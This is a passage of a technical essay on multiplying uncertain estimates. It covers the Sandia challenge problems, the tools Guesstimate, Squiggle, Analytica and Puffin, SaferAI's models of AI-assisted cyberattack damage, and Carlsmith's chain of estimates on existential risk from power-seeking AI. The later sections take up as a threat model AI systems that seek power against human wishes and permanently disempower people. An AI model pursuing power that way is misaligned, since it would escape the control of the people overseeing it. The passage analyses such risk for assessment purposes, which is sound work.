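In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government engineering laboratory, held a workshop in Albuquerque to find out whether analysts with rival theories would give different answers to the same question. Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004), in *Challenge problems*, set out the test. The main model was

$$y=(a+b)^a,$$

and participants had to say what they could conclude about $y$ from the stated information alone. In the easiest of six versions, $a$ lay between 0.1 and 1 and $b$ between 0 and 1. Later versions gave several equally credible intervals, some nested and some contradictory, or a lognormal distribution for $b$ with uncertain parameters. A second model described a mass on a spring.

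In a 2004 journal issue of 22 papers, almost everyone who solved the easiest version of the problem gave the range 0.692 to 2. Two papers gave a lower end of 0.79 because they checked only the corners, while the minimum occurs where $b=0$ and $a$ is about 0.37. *An exploration of alternative approaches to the representation of uncertainty* (Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson, 2003) used random sampling and got 0.7 to 1.98, just missing both ends.

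The bounds for the whole distribution of $y$ also agreed closely, often to two or three decimal places, whether the authors called them p-boxes or belief and plausibility. This was partly because most authors averaged the conflicting sources. For the spring model, Red-Horse and Benjamin got wider bounds than the others, possibly because they combined the sources after running the model instead of before.

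Bounds on the mean of $y$ differed much more. The table gives four versions of the problem, numbered as in the original.

| Information about $a$ and $b$ | Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson | Kozine and Utkin | De Cooman and Troffaes | Ferson and Hajagos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one interval each | – | 0.69 to 2 | 0.69 to 2 | 0.69 to 2 |
| 3c: several conflicting intervals each | – | 1.19 to 1.24 | 0.69 to 2 | 0.95 to 1.25 |
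| 4: interval; lognormal with uncertain parameters | 1 to 3.7 | 0.86 to 1.11 | 1.01 to 4.08 | 0.99 to 4.42 |
| 6: interval; known lognormal | 1.05 to 3 | 1.02 to 2.78 | 1.06 to 2.87 | 1.05 to 2.89 |

The results for problem 3c differ at least partly because the authors combined sources in different ways. De Cooman and Troffaes kept only what all the sources allowed or, when the sources contradicted each other, everything that any source allowed. Ferson and Hajagos averaged the sources. Kozine and Utkin added credibility weights that the problem did not supply.

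Problem 4 had only one source for each input, so its discrepancies need another explanation. The upper limit on the mean of $y$ is easy to check, because the largest mean occurs at $a=1$, where $y=1+b$. The logarithm of $b$ has a mean of at most 1 and a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the mean of $b$ is at most $e^{1+0.5^2/2}=3.08$ and the mean of $y$ is at most 4.08. De Cooman and Troffaes give this figure, and Ferson and Hajagos give a looser but valid one. The other two upper limits are below 4.08, so they exclude a case that the problem allows. Ferson and colleagues suggest that some authors may have cut off the tails of the lognormal, but they could not fully account for the differences. Professional analysts disagreed about a formula with only two inputs, so anyone who applies these methods to a larger model should check the result against simple cases.

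Several probabilists objected to the exercise itself. Cooke called the problems "bizarre" and declined to solve them. Others argued that an analyst can always go back to the engineer and ask for more information, so nobody has to work from an interval alone. Ferson and colleagues answer that engineers sometimes say they don't know, and that it isn't always reasonable for an analyst to insist otherwise. They admit that the attendees were self-selected and that the agreement they found did not include many probabilists.

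## Software for propagating uncertainty

The five-factor chain is a useful test case for software because its exact answers are known. With independent lognormal factors, the product has a median of 0.00032, a mean of 0.00050 and an 11% chance of exceeding the regulator's limit of 0.001. Most sampling programs will reproduce these figures if the user enters the right distributions, but small typing errors can change them substantially.

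### The chain in Guesstimate

Guesstimate is an open-source web spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a distribution instead of a single number. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs it. For example, a user can type `0.1 to 0.4` into five cells and multiply them in a sixth with a formula such as `=AB*AC*AD*AE*AF`, where `AB` to `AF` are the names of the five cells.

As Guesstimate's *Input Types* explains, `0.1 to 0.4` can stand for three different distributions.

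| Shape selected | What 0.1 and 0.4 mean | Mean of factor | Mean of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.25 | 0.00098 |
| Uniform | Lowest and highest possible values | 0.25 | 0.00098 |
| Lognormal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.219 | 0.00050 |

Only the lognormal has the expert's median of 0.2. The other two are centred on 0.25, which nearly doubles the mean of the product and brings it almost to the regulator's limit. The documentation doesn't specify a default, so a reader has to check the shape in every cell. Guesstimate's *4/5/2016 Updates* (2016) announced the lognormal option, so a range in a model last edited before then must have another shape.

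According to Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program draws 5,000 samples for each uncertain expression and multiplies two cells pairwise, the first sample of one by the first sample of the other, and so on. With 5,000 samples, the standard error of the mean for the five-factor chain is about 1.7%.

The uniform stops at 0.4, although the expert gave higher values a 5% chance. The normal and the lognormal have no upper limit, so both allow values above 1, and the normal also goes below zero about 0.3% of the time. For a probability, the user can type `=beta(5,19)`, the beta distribution that came close to the expert's percentiles earlier. The shorthand `1 of 5` also gives a beta centred around 0.2, but with much more uncertainty than the expert expressed. If its parameters are 1 and 4, which give a mean of 0.2, its 90% range is 0.013 to 0.53.

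### The chain in Squiggle

Squiggle, from the same institute, is a small programming language for estimates. The chain takes six lines:

```
x1 = 0.1 to 0.4
x2 = 0.1 to 0.4
x3 = 0.1 to 0.4
x4 = 0.1 to 0.4
x5 = 0.1 to 0.4
y = x1 * x2 * x3 * x4 * x5
```

In Squiggle, a range written with `to` always means a lognormal distribution with the two numbers as its 5th and 95th percentiles, according to *Dist*, a reference page for the language. The lower number must be above zero, so `0 to 0.4` produces an error. Squiggle draws 1,000 samples by default, which puts the standard error of the chain's mean at about 4%, and the user can raise the number of samples.

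To keep a factor below 1, the user can write `beta(5, 19)` or truncate the lognormal with `Dist.truncateRight(0.1 to 0.4, 1)`. If any of the lognormal's draws are above 1, Squiggle deletes them and redraws at random from the rest to restore the original number. The new draws no longer line up with those of other variables. If all five factors depended on a shared variable for attacker skill, a factor redrawn this way would no longer vary with skill. Replacing each draw above 1 with exactly 1 avoids this because every draw keeps its place.

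### One variable or two

Guesstimate and Squiggle treat separately typed ranges as independent. A variable that appears twice in a formula keeps the same draw in both places. Suppose the first two steps of the attack both consist of phishing an employee, and the unknown success rate is the same for both. The correct model has one variable:

```
phish = 0.1 to 0.4
y = phish * phish * x3 * x4 * x5
```

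An analyst who types `0.1 to 0.4` once for each of the two steps assumes that their success rates are independent. A programmer who sees the same range five times can just as easily make the opposite mistake by defining it once as `p` and writing `y = p^5`, which makes all five factors perfectly dependent.

| What the analyst enters | Mean | Chance above 0.001 | Chance above 0.0106 |
|---|---|---|---|
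| Five separate ranges | 0.00050 | 11% | 0.01% |
| One variable for two steps, three separate ranges | 0.00060 | 15% | 0.08% |
| One variable for all five steps | 0.0029 | 29% | 4.8% |

Every factor has the same distribution in all three versions, so checking the inputs one at a time would not reveal either mistake. Typing the phishing range twice makes an outcome above 0.0106 look about eight times rarer than it is.

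Older versions of Squiggle could treat two uses of the same variable as independent. In *Does Squiggle treat multiple instances of the same variable as independent variables?*, an older online discussion, a user calculates the variance of a standard normal variable and gets −0.023 instead of 1. Squiggle had multiplied the variable's deviation from its mean by an independent copy of that deviation, and such products average zero apart from sampling error. The advice was to convert the variable to a sample set, which is a stored list of draws. Squiggle now creates sample sets by default, but a user can still request a formula with the prefix `Sym.`, so it is worth checking for that prefix in someone else's file.

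*Folk Wisdom*, notes on a C library called squiggle.c, argues that when a program hides its samples, a reader who sees `b = 2 * a` cannot tell whether `b / a` is always 2 or the ratio of two independent draws. In C the programmer handles each draw explicitly, which removes the ambiguity but takes much more code. For most users, it is probably enough to compute `b / a` and see whether it varies.

Neither `to` nor a Guesstimate range can specify a correlation between inputs. The usual workaround is to make two inputs depend on a third, as in the attacker-skill model. Squigglepy, a Python package with similar notation, can also impose rank correlations using the Iman–Conover method.

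### The Analytica model of AI existential risk

Analytica displays a model as a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which. To enter one factor of the chain, the user gives the median and a geometric standard deviation, the factor by which values typically spread around it. The formula in Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* turns the expert's median and 95th percentile into

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^{0.608}=1.52,$$

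so the entry is `LogNormal(0.2, 1.52)`.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a much larger Analytica model, with about 150 objects, that readers can run in a web browser. The model is built around a chain of six conditional probabilities from a report by Joe Carlsmith. The first is the probability that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan strategically, a later one is that people deploy such systems that seek power against human wishes, and the last is that the result is an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had asked other researchers to review the report and estimate the six probabilities themselves.

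The model can treat the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample from a distribution. It fits a logit-normal, in which the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, are normally distributed, so no value can exceed 1. Analytica then multiplies the six distributions by Monte Carlo sampling. The article reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but on the fitted model's curve, half of experts are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%.

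The fitted shape is one likely reason for the gap. A probability with a median of 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2 but fall by as much as 0.8. Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 0.5, 0.8 or 0.94, which are evenly spaced in log-odds. The product of their medians is 0.64, but the median of their product is 0.47. The article shows this effect with Carlsmith's estimates, which multiply to 5%. As the spread around each estimate grows, the median of the result falls to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

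The article concludes that the fall in the median does not make the world safer, because a decision about risk depends on the mean. That seems right, but the article also claims that adding uncertainty lowers the median of a product whatever the shape of the distributions. The five-factor chain with lognormal factors is a counterexample. If the factors' medians stay at 0.2, widening their ranges raises the mean of the product but leaves its median at 0.00032.

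The model also treats the six inputs as independent, which is probably unrealistic, according to the article. A reviewer who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others, and fitting each question separately discards that pattern. Sampling each reviewer's answers as a set, as in the earlier section on dependence, would preserve it.

Users can select reviewers, enter their own estimates, and set how much weight the chain gets relative to "outside view" arguments, such as the record of past predictions of catastrophe. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended weighting the two equally, which gives the outside view more influence than the default does. The final percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which settings produced it.

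### Tools for bounds

Programs that calculate with intervals and p-boxes can start from the opposite assumption about dependence. An early example is Ferson's RAMAS Risk Calc, and he described version 4.0 in a 2002 book. In 2021 Gray and colleagues listed free p-box libraries for Python, MATLAB and Julia, and two for R, pba.r and HYRISK. Small research libraries often go unmaintained, so a user should look up the latest release and first run a case with a known answer. The two-factor box from earlier is a suitable test. The chance of a product above 0.08 should be 0 to 25% if the factors are independent and 0 to 50% if their dependence is unknown.

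Gray and colleagues built Puffin, a prototype compiler for Python, for analysts who already have a program and do not want to rewrite it. It finds the lines that set a variable to a number, lets the user replace the number with an interval, a distribution or a p-box, and writes a new program that calculates with these. Every multiplication in the new program has an explicit dependence assumption. If Puffin can't infer the dependence from the code and the user doesn't specify it, Puffin uses the Fréchet bounds, which allow any dependence.

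For the five-factor chain, that default turns the 11% chance of exceeding the limit into a range of 0 to 100%, because the program multiplies two factors at a time. To get a narrower range, the analyst has to enter what they know about dependence. Guesstimate and Squiggle return 11% without a warning if the analyst enters nothing about dependence.

The same phrase can also mean different things in different tools. Puffin treats "1 out of 5" as data, one success in five trials, and represents it by the box between a beta(1, 5) and a beta(2, 4) distribution. The chance that the true rate exceeds 0.4 is then between 8% and 34%. A single beta(1, 4) distribution would give 13%.

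Puffin's automatic mode needs more caution. It infers the uncertainty of each number from how many digits the programmer typed, so 0.2 becomes the interval from 0.15 to 0.25. A script that multiplied the expert's five medians would give

$$[0.15,\,0.25]^5=[0.00008,\;0.00098],$$

which lies entirely below the regulator's limit. The expert's own ranges gave an interval reaching ten times the limit. Rounding is a poor guide to how much anyone knows.

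Gray and colleagues discuss several other difficulties. A line such as `c = a` could mean that `c` is the same quantity as `a`, that the two always rise and fall together, or that `c` merely has the same uncertainty, and a compiler can't tell which the programmer meant. Repeated variables are harder to spot when they are spread over several lines. Interval versions of a program may take 5 to 20 times as long to run. Gray and colleagues expect that editing the code by hand will usually give better results.

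### What the tools show and what they hide

| Tool | Dependence if the user enters nothing | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesstimate | Independent | Every input and its range, on one screen | The shape chosen for each cell |
| Squiggle | Independent | The whole model, as text | Truncation that breaks dependence; the `Sym.` format |
| Analytica | Independent | Which variables affect which | Weights and selections behind the headline figure |
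| Puffin | Unknown | The dependence assumed in each operation | Bounds widened by repeated variables |

A spreadsheet suits a first sketch, and Guesstimate's documentation recommends moving to Crystal Ball for more rigorous work. A model written as text is easier for others to check, because a reviewer can search it for repeated ranges and compare two versions line by line.

### Auditing someone else's model file

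1. List the shape of every input and compare its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles with what the expert said. In the five-factor chain, a median of 0.25 would reveal that someone had left a cell on normal or uniform.
2. List every variable that appears more than once and every range that someone typed more than once. For each, ask whether the uses refer to the same unknown quantity. Subtract a reused variable from itself, which should give exactly zero. Then replace the separate factors with one shared variable and see how far the output moves.
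3. Find the sample count and work out the sampling error. With 1,000 draws, the 11% chance of exceeding the limit has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 5,000 it is 0.4.
4. Look at the largest and smallest draws of every input and of the output. Probabilities above 1 and negative rates show up here. A reported probability of zero may only mean that the sample was too small.
5. Change the random seed, the number from which the program generates its draws, and run the model again. A file with a fixed seed gives identical digits every time, which can look like precision.

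If the model only multiplies and divides lognormals, the auditor can also check it without sampling. *Simple Squiggle*, a small program that accepts a restricted form of the language, handles only these models and computes their results by formula. If the formula and the sampled result differ by more than the sampling error, the file contains a mistake or an unstated assumption.

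## Chained estimates in models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports the results. Each model uses the method of Murray and colleagues to estimate the damage that one kind of attack does in a year, first without AI and then with AI systems of increasing ability. The uplift is the ratio of the damage with AI to the damage without it.

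### Four factors and a longer chain

In every scenario, the expected annual damage is

$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{probability of success}\times\text{damage per success}.$$

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps. For ransomware attacks on small companies by criminals not using AI, SaferAI's most likely values are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group a year, a success probability of 0.064 and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack. Multiplying these gives damage of $102 million a year.

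SaferAI gives that figure only as a rough calculation, because multiplying modes is statistically unsound. Its main results come from Monte Carlo sampling. The table gives the simulated experts' estimates for the same scenario with AI help, as the mode and the 90% range.

| Quantity | AI as of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 12 (3.7 to 58) | 18 (5.1 to 64) |
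| Attempts per group a year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 0.016 (0.0044 to 0.15) | 0.044 (0.013 to 0.18) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.5m) |
| Expected annual damage, with ransoms | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The $103 million and the $102 million without AI are not comparable, although they are close, because one is the peak of a simulated distribution and the other is a product of modes. These can differ widely: with AI as of October 2025, the modes of the ten uncertain steps multiply to 0.037, more than twice the mode of the overall probability.

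### Nine people and five simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated only the scenario of ransomware against small companies. The team named five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors. For each task, the experts estimated the factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert gave 50 best guesses, each with a low value, a high value and a stated confidence, and revised them after a group discussion. To save effort, the team kept the original value for any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

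For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists. In the prompt that Murray and colleagues publish, the model is told that it has been overconfident in the past and asked for a minimum, a maximum and a confidence as well as a best estimate. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

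The team fitted a beta distribution to each probability estimate and a PERT distribution to each count or damage estimate. It treated the PERT's minimum and maximum as adjustable, so the curve can extend beyond the expert's low and high values.

### Drawing one expert at a time

In each Monte Carlo run, the program picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. It could instead have picked an expert separately for each factor. How experts are picked can matter more than the shape of the distributions.

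Suppose one expert puts all five factors of a chain at exactly 0.1 and another puts them all at 0.4. Drawing one expert at random and using all five of their estimates gives a product of either $0.1^5$ or $0.4^5$, with a mean of 0.0051. Drawing an expert separately for each factor gives each factor a mean of 0.25, and the mean of the product is $0.25^5 = 0.00098$.

| | One expert per run | A new expert for each factor |
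|---|---|---|
| Mean of the product | 0.0051 | 0.00098 |
| Chance of exceeding 0.001 | 50% | 19% |

Most of the combinations in the second column, such as two factors at 0.1 and three at 0.4, match no expert's opinion. Drawing by expert can lower the mean as well as raise it. If one expert gives two factors as 0.1 and 0.4 and the other gives them as 0.4 and 0.1, both think the product is 0.04. Drawing by expert returns that value, while mixing their answers gives a mean of 0.0625.

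Drawing by expert is the better choice, but it captures only disagreement between experts. The program still draws each factor independently within one expert's answers. If the five-factor chain came from a single expert, this method would give the same 11% chance of exceeding the regulator's limit as ordinary independent sampling, however strongly that expert thought the factors were linked. It also cannot reveal an error that all the experts share. In an example from Murray and colleagues, testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, so the benchmark scores are too low, and so are the estimates from every risk model that uses them.

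Equal chances also give a single outlying expert a lot of influence over the mean. Suppose eight experts' estimates imply annual damage of $100 million and the ninth's imply $10 billion. The median is $100 million, but the mean is $1.2 billion, which is far from what any expert's estimates imply.

The simulated experts seem to have the opposite problem, because drawing by expert has almost no effect on their results. If the first four quantities in the table above were independent and roughly lognormal, the 90% range of annual recovery costs with AI as of October 2025 would span a factor of about 200. With perfect positive dependence, it would span a factor of nearly 30,000. The simulation gave a range of $6.2 million to $1.4 billion, a factor of 224, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.02. The five personas apparently do not differ consistently in how dangerous they think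 AI is. SaferAI suspects that they may be too similar.

### Conditioning each step on the previous one

SaferAI asked experts to estimate the probability of each step given only the previous step, whereas the exact calculation conditions on all earlier steps. The cyber paper argues that the two are equivalent because an attack fails if any step fails.

The argument has a gap. The whole attack may require every step even though success at one step does not require success at the earlier ones. Suppose 100 attackers each try three steps. Fifty succeed at the first, and the same fifty succeed at the third because it takes the same skill. The second step is a matter of luck, and half of the skilled and half of the unskilled attackers succeed at it. Twenty-five attackers therefore complete all three steps, or 25%. But of the fifty who succeed at step two, only half succeed at step three, so conditioning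 on the previous step alone gives

$$0.5\times0.5\times0.5=12.5\%.$$

The shortcut is exact if success at a step implies success at all the earlier ones. The unskilled attackers would then never get past step two, and anyone who got past it would also pass step three. The shortcut is also exact if the earlier steps provide no information beyond what the previous step gives.

An expert who pictures an attack unfolding in order probably assumes the first condition without being told to. But the paper also says that the order of the factors need not match the order of events, and that one factor may cover a step that attackers repeat several times, so experts could easily picture different things. Asking for the probability "given that every earlier step succeeded" would remove the ambiguity without extra work.

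The paper adds that conditioning on the benchmark score accounts for some of the dependence between steps. Conditioning does account for dependence that comes from the AI system's ability, but not for dependence that comes from attackers' skill or victims' defences, which vary between attacks that use the same AI.

When a step can be done by more than one method, the model assumes that the methods succeed independently. If two methods each work half the time, this assumption gives a 75% chance that at least one works. If both fail against the same well-defended victims, the chance is only 50%. Positive dependence therefore lowers the probability that a step with alternative methods succeeds, although it raises the probability that a chain of steps succeeds.

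Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although a higher probability should attract more attackers. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10, with 5 attackers in the first case and 25 in the second. If each attacker tries once, the mean number of successes is 1.3, but treating the two quantities as independent gives 0.9.

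### Human and simulated results

Modelled damage was higher with AI as of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with AI that could solve the benchmarks completely. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios.

SaferAI could compare people with simulated experts only on the small-company scenario. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of counts and damages were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The uplift in total damage based on the human estimates was larger at both levels of AI ability, and sometimes more than ten times as large.

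Multiplying the estimates turned moderate disagreements into large ones. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 54% lower than the humans', their product would be ten times lower. At 70% lower, it would be 37 times lower. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities, but small errors there also compound. Six probabilities that are each 6% too low give a product that is 31% too low. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on the simulated experts alone, and SaferAI accepts that their totals may be systematically too low.

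For the human experts, the mean total damage was above the interquartile range, so more than three-quarters of the draws were below the mean. This would happen if one or two experts gave very high estimates, as in the example with nine experts, or if several gave ranges with long upper tails. A breakdown of the mean by expert would show which of these happened, and so whether a decision-maker should talk to one or two experts or look for better evidence.

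The paper checks whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as one might expect. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were evidently much too certain given how far they were from the average, unless they knew something the others didn't. This doesn't test calibration, since the whole group could be wrong. Some individual answers were also odd, with one expert giving a value three times lower than the figure without AI and another giving the same estimate for every task, however hard.

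SaferAI reports that the distributions of total damage almost always widened as AI became more capable, but this depends partly on how one measures width. In the small-company scenario with simulated experts, the 90% range grew from about $1.7 billion wide with AI as of October 2025 to $2.9 billion with AI that solves the benchmarks, while the ratio of its top to its bottom fell from 199 to 96. The human experts' distributions became more heavy-tailed as capability increased, even after the team rescaled them to a common width. The simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern, although one would expect more uncertainty about AI systems that nobody has seen yet.

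### Why modelled risk sometimes fell with AI help

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI as of October 2025 lowered the modelled damage. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. SaferAI also found a statistical cause. Where the range without AI was wide and lopsided, the simulated experts often replaced it with a much narrower and more symmetrical one, which lowered the mean.

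A PERT distribution shows how strong the effect can be. With a minimum of 0.5, a mode of 1 and a maximum of 20, its mean is

$$\frac{0.5+4\times1+20}{6}=4.1.$$

If the maximum drops to 3 and nothing else changes, the mean is 1.25, so the factor appears to have fallen by 69% even though the expert's most likely value is the same. Even if the expert thought AI would double the most likely value to 2, the mean would be 1.9, less than half its value without AI. This also distorts comparisons between factors, because SaferAI divides the credit for uplift according to the logarithm of the change in each factor's mean.

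Widening a range raises the mean, as it did in the five-factor chain. This may explain part of the large uplift in the human experts' estimates, since the experts became less certain as AI became more capable. For a decision about total damage, the mean should include that uncertainty, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase to the help that the experts expect AI to give attackers.

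One remedy is to ask experts how much AI changes a factor instead of asking for its new level. The program would draw a value from the distribution without AI and multiply it by the expert's estimate of the uplift, which has its own range. If AI were certain to double the factor, the mean would correctly go from 4.1 to 8.2. With this method, the estimates with and without AI would include the same uncertainty about conditions without AI.

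SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions but considers them useful for relative comparisons, such as ranking risks. That advice is usually sensible for a rough model, but here the narrower ranges directly affect the comparison with and without AI, so the direction of a change is not necessarily more reliable than its size.

### Benchmark settings from October 2025

The models translate benchmark scores into risk, and the scores labelled "state of the art" date from October 2025. The first benchmark, Cybench, has about 40 problems from computer security competitions. SaferAI based its "state of the art" setting on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 problems Anthropic tested. The second, BountyBench, uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Its public leaderboard had no results for newer models, so SaferAI used an older OpenAI system that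 had solved 12.5% of the tasks. SaferAI noted that this score probably understated what AI could do at the time.

SaferAI used rough arithmetic to turn a score into a single "hardest task". It ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and the OpenAI system had solved those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had failed twelve of those 14 tasks and solved three that were much harder.

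The human and simulated results for October 2025 also use different tasks, because the human experts saw only five tasks per benchmark. On Cybench, the human experts considered a problem that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes, while the simulated experts considered one that had taken 43 minutes. The human experts estimated more uplift even though their problem was easier. On BountyBench, the paper's text ranks the human experts' task 13th, within the cut-off of 14, but its table ranks the task 16th. If the table is right, the paper's rule should have selected the task ranked 3rd, and the human estimate for October 2025 is too high under that rule.

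AI systems have improved a great deal in the year since, so the column for October 2025 no longer describes current risk. The column for AI that solves both benchmarks may now describe it better. However, the method can't distinguish between systems above that level, so one that barely completes the hardest task gets the same risk estimate as a far more capable one.

### What the ranges leave out

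The output is a distribution for the expected annual damage, not for the damage in any particular year. The difference is small for common attacks but large for rare ones. With an average of 128 successful attacks a year, as in the rough calculation without AI, chance would typically move the count by about 9%. If an attack on a power grid would cost $5 billion and happens once in ten years on average, the expected damage is $500 million a year, but in about 90% of years the damage is zero. A regulator who wants the probability of losing more than $1 billion next year would need a second loop for this year-to-year (aleatory) variation, which Murray and colleagues mention as a possible extension.

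The experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack. Murray and colleagues expect this to understate the total if a few attacks cause most of the harm, so they recommend modelling the tail of extreme losses separately. The fixed maximum of a PERT distribution makes the problem worse by excluding larger losses.

Other omissions push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. The cyber paper suggests allowing for safeguards by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets access, but that factor should apply only to the increase in damage from AI. If damage is $100 million without AI and $300 million with it, and 30% of attackers get access, the expected damage is about $160 million, not $90 million, because attackers without access can still attack as before.

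### Checks on the estimates

Nobody can yet compare the totals with real outcomes, so checks so far have covered only parts of the process. Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of twelve probabilities in a model, after warning him that it might contain false values. He objected to all three, but his corrections were mild. For example, the team had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and he called the range "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. Review of this kind probably catches large errors but may correct them only partly, and the remaining errors multiply along the chain.

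The simulated experts have passed some tests of consistency. When Murray and colleagues based the same estimate on Cybench and then on BountyBench, for AI systems with known scores on both, the answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares panels of simulated experts with known results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and finds correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. These correlations are encouraging for ranking tasks but are weaker evidence for a risk model, because correlation does not measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. Simulated experts who always gave 30% of the true value would have a perfect correlation with the truth, but the product of three such estimates would be too low by a factor of 37.

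At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants worried that simulated experts were too new and had too little empirical support. Many still wanted them tested, because suitable human experts are scarce and consulting them is slow and expensive.

In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's modellers have since said that using only two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the approach. Some experts had said that the task they were given had little to do with the step they had to estimate. The team is working on adding other evidence, including more realistic tests and incident records.

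### Models of other kinds of misuse

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same combination of expert panels and Monte Carlo sampling for biological risks. Cyberattack analysts can start from decades of incident records, but no comparable database exists for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. The paper therefore puts more emphasis on training experts in calibration and recording their disagreements. Taking all the estimates in each Monte Carlo run from one expert would also matter more for biological risks, since experts with little shared data can more easily be consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

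*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses a program instead of an expert panel to estimate the probability that each step in an AI system's written answer succeeds. The program bases each estimate on the 20 most similar examples in a reference set, then simulates many attempts and weights the successful ones by expected casualties. The spread across simulated attempts mainly reflects chance, and running more of them does not reduce the uncertainty about the probabilities. If a prediction of 0.5 meant that 10 of the 20 examples had succeeded, its standard error would be 0.11. With ten such steps and independent errors, the standard error of the overall probability of success would be about 80% of that probability.

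A survey can also ask about the outcome directly instead of estimating each step in the chain. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti asked experts what would happen if AI systems that could help create self-spreading malicious software were widely available. In that scenario, the median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, but using the median protects the result from a single extreme answer, and there are no separate factors whose errors could multiply.

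A reader in the discussion of SaferAI's models guessed that asking experts directly for the total risk would do better than the models. The argument for a chain is that people can see which step they disagree about, whereas two experts who give 5% and 15% for a disaster may not know why they differ. An analyst can also use both methods, by asking an expert to estimate every factor and then the total, and comparing that total with the product of the factors. If the product is ten times the direct estimate, at least one of the two is wrong, and the expert is the best person to work out which.

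## Chained estimates of existential risk from AI

A chained model can also estimate the probability of an event that has never happened and could happen only once. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates how likely AI systems outside human control are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy its long-term potential. His six premises form the chain of conditional probabilities at the core of the Analytica model described earlier.

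| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
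| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't satisfy every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but the note announcing this has no new figures for the premises. Modest increases in several of the probabilities can double the product. If the first five were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the result would be 10.4%.

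He also tried low and high values for every premise and got answers from about 1% to 40%. Six premises at 46% each give 1%, and six at 86% each give 40%, so two people can differ 40-fold on the conclusion while differing by less than a factor of two on each premise. When he sampled the premises from distributions instead, the range narrowed, but he warns that this missed some of the correlations between them.

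Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise dates from April 2021, and he invites readers who expect faster or slower AI progress to replace it. A reader who is certain of the first premise and keeps his other estimates gets an overall risk of 7.9%.

### Empty galaxies

The dispute over how to treat uncertainty in this chain began with *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper about the Drake equation. The equation multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, to estimate the number $N$ of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. People usually enter one value per factor and get a large $N$, which makes it seem paradoxical that we have detected none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this paradox, known as the Fermi paradox, comes from treating the factors as known.

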